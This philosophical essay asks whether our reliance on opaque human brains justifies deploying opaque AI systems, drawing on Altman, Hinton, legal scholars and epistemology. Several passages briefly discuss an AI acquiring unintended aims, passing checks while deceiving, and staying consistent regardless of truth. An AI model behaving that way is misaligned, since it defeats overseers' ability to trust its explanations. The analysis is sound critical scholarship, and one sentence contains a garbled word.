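# Does our reliance on human brains we do not understand justify deploying AI systems we do not understand?

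## What the argument says and what it could prove

The argument from human opacity defends using artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose inner workings nobody understands. A system is opaque when an observer can see what goes in and what comes out, but does not understand how the system gets from one to the other. Engineers call such a system a black box. People rely on human brains, their own and other people's, without knowing how a brain arrives at a decision. The argument's defenders conclude that if we can accept that ignorance, then ignorance of what happens inside an AI system is no reason to avoid using it.

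Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a much-quoted version of the argument on 30 May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, was interviewing him at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva. Altman had just said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the research that tries to work out from a system's internal activity what it is computing. Thompson asked whether that was an argument against releasing ever more powerful models. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, and that Thompson can still follow rules and explain why he thinks something. Altman added that there are other ways to understand a system and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models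 was extremely well characterised. A news report from the following week, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), gives the same remarks about the brain in a different order. Earlier in May, Altman had told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people can understand these systems "in important ways", and that he was not sure that asking what every artificial neuron does was even the right question.

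Others had made this argument earlier. Pande (2018), in the New York Times opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence's 'Black Box' Is Nothing to Fear*, used the example of a doctor's diagnosis. In a reply, *Fear the Black Box*, the web technologist Robin Berjon summarizes the argument: AI is no more of a black box than human intelligence is, and since we trust human intelligence, we need not fear AI. Also in 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, told Wired that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations from AI systems. He said that people cannot explain how they do most of what they do either, and that regulators should judge the systems by how they perform.

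Hinton has since become one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, and he still compares AI systems to brains. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said that once a network becomes really complicated, we know no more about what is happening in it than about what is happening in your brain. He also said that such systems might take over from humanity, and he called for experiments to understand them and for governments to regulate them. He did not take back his remark to Wired in that interview. The two positions are consistent, because a person can think both that compulsory explanations are a bad rule and that the systems are dangerous. But his case shows that someone can fully accept the comparison with brains and still not be reassured by it.

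### Why the makers of a neural network do not know how it works

The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights set by a training process, rather than on rules written by a programmer. It consists of layers of units that each do little more than simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes a number on. For example, a unit that receives 0.5 and 2, with weights of 3 and −0.5, adds 1.5 and −1 to get 0.5. Most networks then apply one more simple step to the sum, such as turning any negative number into zero.

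The weights and the output are more or less random at first. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the right answer is the next piece of some real text, and the makers usually train the model further to act as an assistant. Hinton told CBS News that designing the learning procedure is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. The procedure uses the data to produce networks that are good at doing things, but their designers do not really understand how the networks do them.

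Researchers can read every weight in an AI, but a single weight means little by itself. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that is critical of AI development, contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what each number in it stood for, and predicted with some confidence how changing the number would change the play, because they had put it there for a purpose. The page also gives the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. A description of the differential in terms of quantum fields would be true, but it wouldn't help someone who asks how the gears work. Similarly, the weights describe an AI completely, but not at a level that explains how it works.

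Few people who know the field dispute any of this. However, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the problem. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the statement false, and a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate conceded under questioning that it was not true.

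Our ignorance of AI systems resembles our ignorance of the brain in that we know roughly how the parts behave and how learning changes the connections between them, but nobody can trace a particular decision through the whole system. Hinton put the largest chatbots of 2023 at about a trillion connections and the brain at about a hundred trillion. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to access, because no instrument can read out every connection in a living brain, whereas a network's owner can copy, read and alter all of it. Interpretability researchers have made some progress by doing so. *If Anyone Builds It* nonetheless maintains that neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about their systems. The page gives no measure for that comparison, and it is hard to see what the measure would be. Brain researchers also disagree about how much they know. *If we already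 understood the brain, would we even know it?*, a post on the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's website, reports that nearly all of them will say they know very little, but doubts that this is true.

### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. An accountant may have kept a small firm's books for ten years without anyone ever examining her neurons. Does the firm's owner understand her?

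He has no *mechanistic understanding* of her, which would mean knowing which internal parts and steps produce her behaviour, well enough to predict what changing them would do. No neurologist has it either, and none could say which cells led her to enter an invoice under March rather than April, or how her bookkeeping would change if a given cluster of cells stopped firing.

He may well have *understanding by reasons*. She entered the invoice under March because the goods arrived in March and she believes the delivery date determines the month. This explains her action through her beliefs and aims, and it lets a colleague work out what she would have done if the goods had come a week later.

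He can also rely on her *predictable behaviour*. Even if he knows no accounting, he knows that she closes the books by the fifth of each month and that her totals agree with the bank's. A record like this can support a good deal of trust, but it helps him less in a new situation, such as a new tax or the offer of a bribe. Knowing her reasons would help him there.

All three appear in Altman's answer in Geneva. He granted that we lack mechanistic understanding of both Thompson and the models. For Thompson, he then offered mostly reasons, since Thompson can follow rules and say why he thinks something, but for the models he offered predictable behaviour. To complete the comparison, he would have had to show that asking a model for its reasons gets you what asking Thompson for his does, and he did not try to.

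Berjon challenges the same point using Pande's own example of a doctor. We expect a doctor to explain her reasoning in steps that another doctor could check, so that colleagues can find where she went wrong or tell a brilliant insight from a blunder. We don't expect her to list the order in which her neurons fired, which would be gibberish. Much of machine learning, Berjon wrote, offers only the software equivalent of that list. He was writing before chatbots could answer the question "why?" in fluent sentences. His objection now needs restating, because chatbots do give explanations, but those explanations may not be true.

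### The premises and what follows from them

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises.

1. We do not understand how human brains produce decisions.
2. We are justified in relying on people all the same.
3. AI systems are opaque in no worse way than human brains.

People have drawn at least three conclusions from these, which I list from the weakest to the strongest.

- Opacity alone does not rule an AI system out.
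- Machines should face the same demands for transparency as people who make the same decisions.
- Deploying AI systems that nobody understands is justified.

Whether the premises are true depends on which kind of understanding they refer to. We do not understand the brain's mechanisms, but it is false, or at least far too sweeping, to say that we do not understand people's reasons, since the owner knows why the invoice is under March. The claim that AI systems are no worse must therefore also be about mechanism, or the argument changes its subject. Some defenders go further and say that the reasons people give are no guide to what really moved them. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and points out a gap in it. Its defenders cite psychological evidence that people are frequently mistaken about their own motives, but that evidence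 does not support their conclusion that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's.

I think opacity alone does not rule a system out. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule "never rely on what nobody understands", and the accountant is one. A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* gives several more: the weather, rocket exhaust, the immune system, and the brain of every other human on the planet. We cannot reduce any of these to a simple diagram of causes, yet the commenter is still comfortable flying on a plane. We can also control a thing at one point without being able to intervene at every other, as engineers do when they steer rocket exhaust by changing the rocket.

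But this conclusion does not answer Thompson, who had asked whether ignorance was *an* argument against releasing stronger models. A consideration can count against doing something without settling the matter. Altman had said a few moments earlier that the more we can understand about what happens in the models, the better, which seems to concede that ignorance is a drawback. If release is justified despite that drawback, the justification has to come from what he said next, about well-characterised behaviour and systems generally considered safe and robust. The comparison with brains does not strengthen those claims.

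The demand for equal treatment goes further. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues, 2019) defends this demand, which requires that whatever makes a modest amount of transparency good enough in people should make the same amount good enough in machines. The conclusion that deployment is justified requires still more, and the three premises are not enough to establish it.

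### The missing premise

If a stranger asked for the accountant's job and the passwords to the firm's bank account, the owner would be foolish to treat him like the accountant, even though their brains are equally opaque. The owner relies on her because she hola qualification, he has ten years of her work, an auditor checks the books, and he could take her to court. None of these reasons involves knowledge of her neurons, and none applies to the stranger merely because his brain is just as opaque. If equal opacity does not justify extending trust from one person to another, it can hardly justify extending it from a person to a machine.

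So the argument needs a fourth premise, that whatever justifies relying on people despite their opacity also holds for AI systems, or that something else justifies relying on AI systems. Berjon similarly finds two unstated assumptions in Pande's case, that the two kinds of opacity have the same nature and that only opacity bears on trust. He thinks both are false.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as we are. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are nonetheless stable, uniform across people and safe, while AI systems change quickly and are built from very different data and for very different goals. If new kinds of humans appeared who changed that fast and might care that little about us, he says, we should not entrust our decisions to them either, so his objection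 is not a prejudice against machines. I think "safe" is too strong, given what people have done to each other from motives nobody foresaw. His argument could rest on the weaker claim that human failures fall within a range we have long experience of. Hill also allows that people who fear AI may be mistaken, but human opacity is no evidence that they are.

Altman's own remarks give this line of argument some support. Later in the Geneva interview, according to Digital Watch, he called it a mistake to assume that the systems are human-like in their thinking, capabilities or limitations, and said that he tries to think of them as an alien intelligence. They could still be no more opaque than brains, but the difference makes it harder to justify trusting them on the same grounds as we trust each other.

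Writers have proposed other differences between humans and AI systems. Peters argues that people who give a reason for a decision tend to hold themselves to it afterwards, which makes them more predictable, and that AI explanation systems do not do this. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, points to the social surroundings of a human decision, which can explain the decision even when the person who made it cannot. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* observes that human preferences are mostly not too crazy, and that people whose preferences are crazy do not have superhuman capabilities.

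These differences don't refute the argument, because a defender can accept them all and offer other grounds for deployment. Berjon, despite his criticism, points out that medicine uses treatments whose mechanism nobody understands once clinical trials have established that they are safe and effective, and suggests that an algorithm that affects people's lives could go through trials at least as thorough. That may be a good case for deploying some systems, but it rests on the trials, so a critic would have to ask what the trials can show.

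### Oneself, other people and animals

The phrase "we rely on brains" also covers several kinds of reliance that do not all have the same justification. People cannot avoid relying on their own brains, since even deciding to distrust one's brain requires using it. Whatever justification this provides does not extend to a product that a company can choose not to release.

In any given case, we can choose whether to rely on another person and how much. A business owner may let his accountant pay suppliers but not take out loans, and he can dismiss her. The argument has to be modeled on this kind of reliance, which comes with checks on the person relied on.

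Animals are an awkward case for both sides. A blind person trusts a guide dog at a busy crossing, though the dog cannot give reasons and is unlike us in most of the ways that matter between people. Anyone who holds that reliance always requires reasons, or always requires a mind like ours, has to account for this trust. But the dog's trainers have tested it and rejected other dogs, its job is narrow, its handler can overrule it, and people have lived with dogs for thousands of years. It is also easy to put a limit on the harm the dog could do. A commenter under the same forum post makes that point about new plant varieties and medicines, which breeders and chemists also produce without full understanding. The commenter argues that a drug endangers only those who take it, and that a plant will not resist our control in ways that are unusual for plants. A program that checks X-rays for a single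 disease might earn trust on the same grounds as a guide dog. A program that holds the firm's passwords and acts without supervision is doing the accountant's job, and could do far more harm than any dog.

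## The case for holding people and machines to one standard

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks. It also wanted regulators in fields such as law, medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. Judges, doctors and loan officers work under no such rule. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* cites the committee's report as an example of a double standard that demands more transparency from machines than from people who make the same decisions. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan fear that such a rule will keep better tools out of the fields that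 would benefit most from them, and leave the decisions to people who could not satisfy the rule either.

They think people should have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision, and they disagree with the committee only about what kind.

### What a judge can and cannot disclose

Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for two years. She can list the factors she considered and say that his earlier convictions counted for more than his guilty plea. Zerilli and colleagues think that reasons like these are extremely useful and generally enough. But she cannot disclose how her brain came to give the convictions more weight, because neuroscientists know little about that stage of a decision. She also cannot rule out influences she never noticed, or be sure that the motives she gives are her real ones. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of psychological and legal research which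 found that prejudicial press coverage sways judges much as it sways jurors. They also quote a researcher who says loan decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds, so that a well-dressed young applicant does better than an unshaven one.

Legal procedure catches only some of this. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until she finds support for it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and the losing side often needs permission to appeal at all. Deciding in groups forces people to justify themselves to each other, but their justifications need not be good. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if he said he had to make copies than if he gave no reason, although having to make copies was hardly a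 reason to go first. The article acknowledges that a photocopier queue is not a public committee, and the experiment seems weak grounds for doubting what committees do.

### The level at which people explain themselves

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett for their account of a good explanation. Dennett described three stances for explaining and predicting what something does. From the *physical stance*, we use physics and chemistry, for example to work out where a dropped stone will land. From the *design stance*, we rely on how a thing's parts work together or on what someone built it to do. Dennett's example is a small child who can work a video recorder without knowing what goes on inside, because she knows what will happen when she presses the buttons. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what makes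 sense given those beliefs and desires.

The article gives the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night. From the intentional stance, we would say that she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. We explain people by their reasons in this way both in daily life and in court. A record of neurons would help neither Mary's friends nor the colleagues of Berjon's doctor. People who ask why someone did one thing rather than another usually want the main factor, not every cause. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires really exist in the brain, but Zerilli and colleagues leave that open. They need only the claim that talk of beliefs and desires usefully summarizes a process too complicated to describe in full.

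Nobody asks a judge to explain her decisions from the physical or the design stance. The article concludes that nobody should demand such explanations for a program that does part of a judge's work either, and that the decisions of both should be explained at the level of reasons. For a program, the nearest equivalent is usually a statement of how much each factor counted. In car insurance examples that the article reprints from Binns and colleagues, a driver might learn that her trips at night raised her predicted risk of an accident and her age lowered it, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Engineers can produce such statements without examining the network's internal workings. They feed it altered versions of the driver's record, see how the output changes, and build a simpler model of how the network behaves for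 similar records.

The statement about the 10% is a good explanation in some ways, since the driver can check it against her own records, dispute it if the insurer has miscounted her trips, or drive less at night. But Mary also tells us what she is trying to achieve and why last week's spending matters to it. The driver learns which facts moved the result, but not whether the system treats night driving as dangerous in itself or as a sign of something else, such as shift work. If the insurer wanted to know how the system would treat a nurse who has just moved to day shifts, the list of factors might mislead it. The simpler model may also match the network's answers in cases close to the driver's, but for the wrong reasons. Zerilli and colleagues accept that explanations of a computer's decisions will not normally consist of beliefs and desires as such. They are confident that the substitutes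 are good enough for the people affected, and for many routine decisions that seems right.

### When it is fair to ask more of machines

The article argues that how much transparency we ask for should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. We can check a decision-maker's credentials, such as a professional's degree or a certificate a program earned before it was bought. We can also keep checking performance through independent reviews, annual reports and published reasons. A program that ranks web pages may need only the credentials. Parole decisions need both kinds of check, whether a board or a program makes them.

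Zerilli and colleagues allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little point in adopting tools no better than the people they replaced. This is a large exception, since many advocates of AI claim it has this potential. It applies more readily to accuracy and bias than to transparency, because Zerilli and colleagues knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

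Zerilli and colleagues are less sympathetic to other arguments for holding machines to a higher standard. One is that a single algorithm can determine the outcome of millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that wide reach means high stakes, which should raise the standard for people and machines alike. Another is that we can dismiss, fine or imprison people but not programs. They reply that we need such threats because people's motives lead them astray, and that machines, which have no such motives, already start at the level to which punishment brings people.

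That reply made sense for the tools they had in mind, which predicted whether a prisoner would reoffend or recommended where police should patrol. It is much less convincing for a system trained to pursue goals through many steps that it chooses itself. Training might give such a system an aim its makers never intended, and because the system is opaque, they could not rule this out by reading its weights. So the reply assumes something about the machine that is hard to check.

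### The human process as the baseline

The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) make a similar case about government in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. They define an algorithm broadly, as a series of steps for reaching a result, and count both the human brain and official procedures as algorithms. On this definition, governments already depend on algorithms that are complicated, far from transparent and prone to bias. Coglianese and Lai therefore argue that officials should ask whether a digital system would do better than the people who do the job now, not whether it is perfect.

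Human administration can be slow and inconsistent. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short essay version of the argument, mentions that the US tax authority faced a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) adds that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another, and that sentences vary with the defendant's race. It cites research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no change in crime, and that inspectors who used one to choose which plants to visit could find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. These are estimates of what would happen, not results from courts or agencies that had switched to algorithms.

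*Assessing Automated Administration* finds no insuperable legal barrier in the United States to agencies switching to automated decisions. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, an earlier article in Coglianese's series on automated government, distinguishes "fishbowl transparency", which means letting the public see what officials do, from "reasoned transparency", which means giving reasons for decisions. Neither requires anything close to total transparency. The article holds that an agency using an algorithm can still satisfy its duty to give reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. This is less than Zerilli and colleagues ask for. A woman who loses her disability benefit would learn how the system works in general, but not necessarily what in her own file counted against her.

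Lawyers have criticized the case too. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call it the "Awful Human Argument" because it moves from the claim that human decisions are often awful to the claim that machines can decide better. They consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. Using the word "algorithm" for both the rules of a benefits hearing and the steps in an official's brain also hides a difference between them. Anyone can read the rules and a court can enforce them, but neither is possible for the steps in the brain. Replacing the official with a machine might keep the rules or remove them, and comparing error rates would not show which.

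Coglianese and Lai recommend that an agency consider automation only under three conditions, according to *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, their law school's summary of the article. The agency must be able to define the objective precisely, the task must recur often enough to supply plenty of data, and retraining must be able to keep up with changes in the world. The agency should then test whether the system meets its goal and how it affects both the people directly subject to it and the wider public. Deciding which factories to inspect can meet these conditions, but a general assistant that takes on whatever its users ask for mostly cannot, because nobody can state in advance what counts as doing it well. So the legal argument, though careful and quite persuasive within its limits, gives little support to deploying the kind of system Altman was defending in Geneva.

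### A test of prediction

The recent position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* extends the complaint about double standards to modern language models. It rejects both the demand to hold AI back until we understand its mechanisms and the assumption, common to interpretability's advocates and critics, that mechanistic understanding is the right goal. No science has achieved such understanding for any biological system of similar complexity. Hospitals and airlines choose surgeons and pilots by testing how they behave, without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work. The paper attributes the demand for more from AI to human exceptionalism. It also says brains and language models have much in common, including a correlation of 0.79 between brain activity and models in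 next-word prediction, and infers that both should face shared standards of evaluation.

Its proposed standard is a Predictive Understanding Benchmark. Researchers could enter any method, whether based on a model's internals or only on its behaviour, and each method would have to predict what the model does in four settings of increasing difficulty. The scoring would reward well-calibrated probabilities, so overstating certainty would not improve a method's score. The hardest test would check whether a method that worked on one model also worked on another.

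This view is less hostile to interpretability than the paper's title suggests, because it would favour an internal method that predicted behaviour well. Interpretability researchers already accept prediction as part of their aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The two sides disagree over whether predictions must come from knowledge of mechanisms or can come from any method that works.

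The paper reports a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, using two sets of questions that test whether models give true answers. The internal method was a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers passing between the model's layers. The rival method used features of the model's observable behaviour. Outside the conditions the methods were fitted in, the probe had a Brier score of 0.501 and the behavioural method had a score of 0.104, where lower is better.

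A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities that a forecaster gives and what actually happens, so lower is better. For a question with two possible outcomes, one version of the score adds the squared gaps for both. A forecaster who always says 50% then gets 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which fits the paper's statement that the probe fell to chance. A score of 0.104 is about what a forecaster would get by giving 77% every time to the outcome that then occurred. (In the other common version, which counts only one of the gaps, always saying 50% earns 0.25, and 0.501 would be much worse than chance.)

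One small pilot is weak evidence against examining a model's internals, even when the result looks as bad as this one. Gemma-2-2B has between two and three billion weights, and Hinton estimated that the largest chatbots of 2023 were hundreds of times bigger. A linear probe is about the simplest internal method, so its failure on data unlike its training data tells us little about better methods. Answering factual questions is also very different from the conduct that worries critics of AI.

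The behavioural score needs a control too. Suppose a small model got 19 out of every 20 questions wrong. A forecaster who knew only that, and put the chance of failure at 95% each time, would score 0.095, slightly better than 0.104, without understanding anything about any particular answer. *Pando* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models that do not explain themselves, warns that comparisons without proper controls can reward plausible stories that don't improve prediction. They can also credit an internal method with finding information that researchers could have got by simply asking the model. The pilot does support the paper's own modest conclusion that the ranking of methods can change from one setting to another, so researchers should not test them in only one.

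Even a good benchmark would not settle how to judge people and machines by the same standard. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a language model's results on human intelligence or personality tests should not be read as measurements of human-like traits, because psychologists developed and checked those tests on people. They want tests designed for AI. Examiners who watch a pilot fly well for an hour can infer a great deal about the rest of the pilot's ability, because they know which skills occur together in people. If skills occur together differently in a model, giving it the same examination would not hold it to the same standard.

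### Trust through questioning

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematical geneticist, suggest another way of treating people and machines alike. In an article for Warwick Business School, they accept that people are poor guides to their own thinking and often make up plausible stories after the fact. They argue that we can still deal with one another because we don't take each other's explanations at face value. We ask what people would have done if the facts had been different, point out when they contradict what they said yesterday, and watch whether their answers stay consistent over months. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI systems in the same way for as long as we use them, not just in safety tests before release. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026) similarly describes explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information.

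In earlier versions of the case, Zerilli and colleagues mostly imagine a decision followed by an explanation, which the person affected can accept or dispute. Chater and Myers improve on this by adding follow-up questions, which can expose a bad explanation. If a bookkeeping program says that it entered an invoice under March because the goods arrived then, the firm's owner can ask what it would have done with an April delivery. Unlike with a human accountant, he can also give a fresh copy of the program the same invoice with the delivery date changed to April. If the copy still enters it under March, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

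Chater and Myers concede that we have better grounds for trusting people's justifications than a language model's. We trust other people partly because they share our cognitive architecture, evolutionary history and experience of having a body, so it is reasonable to infer that their justifications are related to what went on in their heads. That inference is much less secure for a language model, whose justification may have no reliable connection with the computation behind its answer. They also concede that a capable system, human or artificial, could pass every check and still be unreliable in ways that matter, or be deceiving us. They say that understanding the internal mechanisms still matters a great deal for safety.

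These concessions are larger than the article suggests. Consistency is evidence of honesty in people partly because lying consistently is hard, since a liar must remember for years what she told whom. Language models learn to produce coherent text, and a system that can search its earlier answers could easily stay consistent with them. It might therefore pass the checks on its conversation whether or not its explanations are true. Checks on its actions, such as the altered invoice, are harder to pass this way.

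### Working dogs and their handlers

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood compares AI systems to animals instead of people. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that in fields such as medicine and war we should at first treat opaque, autonomous systems as relevantly like dogs, and the people who work with them as handlers rather than users. Handlers need training and a sense of what their dogs can and can't do. If a dog bites a bystander, we hold its handler responsible. Wood thinks that using the word "handler" for AI systems would likewise make clear that people are responsible for what the systems do.

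He also separates two kinds of trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust is about whether something is capable and reliable, while moral trust is about whether it is sincere and ethical. A weapons system might hit enemy vehicles every time without accounting for nearby civilians. A system that fired less reliably because its designers had built in restraint could deserve more moral trust. Two groups can also reasonably judge the same drone differently, since an army at war may want the lethality that makes the drone useless to peacekeepers. Anyone who says that an opaque system has earned trust through its record should therefore specify what it is trusted to do.

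Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in many respects. He offers it as a starting point and would drop the parts of our relationships with animals that don't suit machines. He hopes that people will eventually treat the systems as collaborators. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Andrew Rebera (2026) hold that machines, strictly speaking, only execute processes and do not decide or choose anything, which few people would say of a dog.

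Wood and Rebera also describe the conditions under which a human in charge can help. In one of their examples, security staff use an opaque program to spot threats, and it flags an unarmed man. A member of staff checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing happens. If the same program controls a weapon that can fire on its own, perhaps out of radio range, nobody may be able to stop it. Because the program is opaque, the staff may not know which mistakes to guard against, and so cannot avoid using it where it would make them. In other cases, the person may be too slow to intervene or too ready to trust the machine. Wood and Rebera want to rely on people with good character and well-trained judgement who have at least a minimal understanding of how their system works, but they warn that judgement is a limited resource.

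A dog handler also has the advantage of working with the same dog over time. Wood and Rebera note that developers can retrain a machine-learning system within weeks or months, sometimes before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. A handler's sense of how the system behaves may then be out of date without her knowing it. Wood's approach allows the machine to be opaque but requires much more of the people around it. It is sensible for a system that changes slowly, does a limited job and leaves its handler time to step in.

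### What the case depends on

Except for Wood, these writers mostly argue from what we accept in people to what we should accept in machines. That inference works only if people's transparency is what makes it reasonable to rely on them. A bank may lend to a homeowner after a few questions because it can take her house if she doesn't repay. It can ask a borrower with no property for three years of accounts without applying a double standard, because it wants to be equally sure of repayment from both, and the house already provides part of that assurance.

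A judge's brief reasons may be enough because she is also subject to safeguards like those that let the business owner rely on his accountant. If much of our confidence in her comes from these safeguards, we would be less sure of a machine that gave equally brief reasons without them. Asking the machine for more would then hold both to one standard.

Zerilli and colleagues anticipate part of this, which is why they argue that appeals, committees and punishments achieve less than we suppose. But even if these safeguards are weak, it doesn't follow that the reasons people give justify our reliance on them. Zerilli and colleagues argue for a less demanding standard for machines by showing that those reasons are often incomplete or false, and the more convincing that evidence is, the less likely it is that the reasons justify relying on people.

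Defenders of a single standard could reply that people have earned trust by how they behave, regardless of how good their reasons are. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding* takes a similar view, and Chater and Myers could say much the same about people who have stood up to years of questioning. A machine would then have to earn trust by its own behaviour, and we would need some reason to expect it to behave in new situations as it did in old ones. With people, part of the reason is that they are built like us, as Chater and Myers concede and Hill insists.

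## The case that human brains are a special case

If we trust people partly because they are built like us, our trust in them sets no precedent for trusting machines that are built differently. Hill and others argue along these lines. An older philosophical reason for treating brains as special is that nobody has an alternative to using their own. This reason supports a much narrower conclusion, because it covers each person's reliance on their own brain but not on other people's.

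### Nobody can check their own faculties from outside

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked whether it is rational to trust perception, memory, reasoning and our other basic sources of belief as much as we do. He saw that we cannot answer this by consulting those same sources. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports, he compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, since the man will say yes either way.

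Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, worked the problem out in detail. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window because you can see one. Someone else could look too, but they would be trusting their own eyes. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs, or at the output of any instrument that reads them. Nor does it help that trusting our senses lets us make successful predictions, or that different observers usually agree, because we learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that observers agree by listening to them.

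Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises that come from the source itself. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone could list a large sample of perceptual beliefs, report that 97% of them were true, and conclude that perception is reliable. Her argument isn't circular in the usual sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises, but she already treats perception as reliable when she accepts the items on her list. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*.

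Alston still allows that we can be justified in trusting our senses. On many theories of knowledge, a person who sees a tree and has no reason for doubt is justified in believing it is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. She can then use many such beliefs as evidence that they are. Her argument could not persuade anyone who doubted the senses, because that person would reject its premises. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston was less satisfied with this result. He pointed out that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its own record could show that too, so such arguments don't help us tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. He also tried to defend our basic sources on practical grounds, but *Circularity and Stability* argues that this attempt fails too.

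An AI system is not a basic source. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge, which the encyclopedia also discusses, shows why that matters. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates. Each time it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and after many such notes she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Most people feel that she has cheated, and she has no excuse, because she could have checked the tank with a dipstick. We can likewise check an AI system's answers against evidence that doesn't come from the system, and if we can't, we can decline to use it. Nobody can check their own mind as a whole against independent evidence, or decline to use it.

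People do have some choice about which faculties they rely on. A man with a failing memory can write things down, and a tired driver can pull over. But they are using one faculty to make up for another, so they still rely on their brains.

None of this covers our reliance on other people. Reid did count testimony, meaning what others tell us, among the basic sources, and children have to believe a great deal before they can check any of it. Alston leaves testimony off his list. Whether or not testimony is a basic source, we can usually check a particular person, as the owner of the small firm can check his accountant. So defenders of the argument from human opacity can't cite our reliance on our own brains as a precedent, but they can still cite our reliance on other people, such as the accountant.

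### Predicting another person from one's own case

A critic who wants to exclude the accountant too needs a difference between her and a machine. Critics usually point to *shared human nature*, meaning the body, development, emotions and ways of thinking that let people use themselves as a guide to predicting others. A theory in the philosophy of mind explains how such prediction might work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) calls our everyday ability to work out what others think and feel "mindreading", and says we depend on it to predict other people and coordinate with them. Philosophers and psychologists long assumed that we do this by applying a tacit theory of how minds work, with rules such as "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want". In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that we use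 our own minds as a model instead. Gordon called this simulation and Heal called it replication. Alvin Goldman, who conceives of it somewhat differently, became one of its most influential defenders. For example, suppose the owner wonders what his accountant would do if a supplier offered her money to approve an inflated invoice.

1. He imagines being in her position and adjusts for the differences he knows about. She would spot the inflated figure at once, for example, and she has a professional qualification to lose.
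2. He lets his own thoughts and feelings respond to the imagined offer, without acting on them. Perhaps he is tempted for a moment, then thinks of being caught, and finds that he would refuse.
3. He attributes the result to her, and expects her to refuse.

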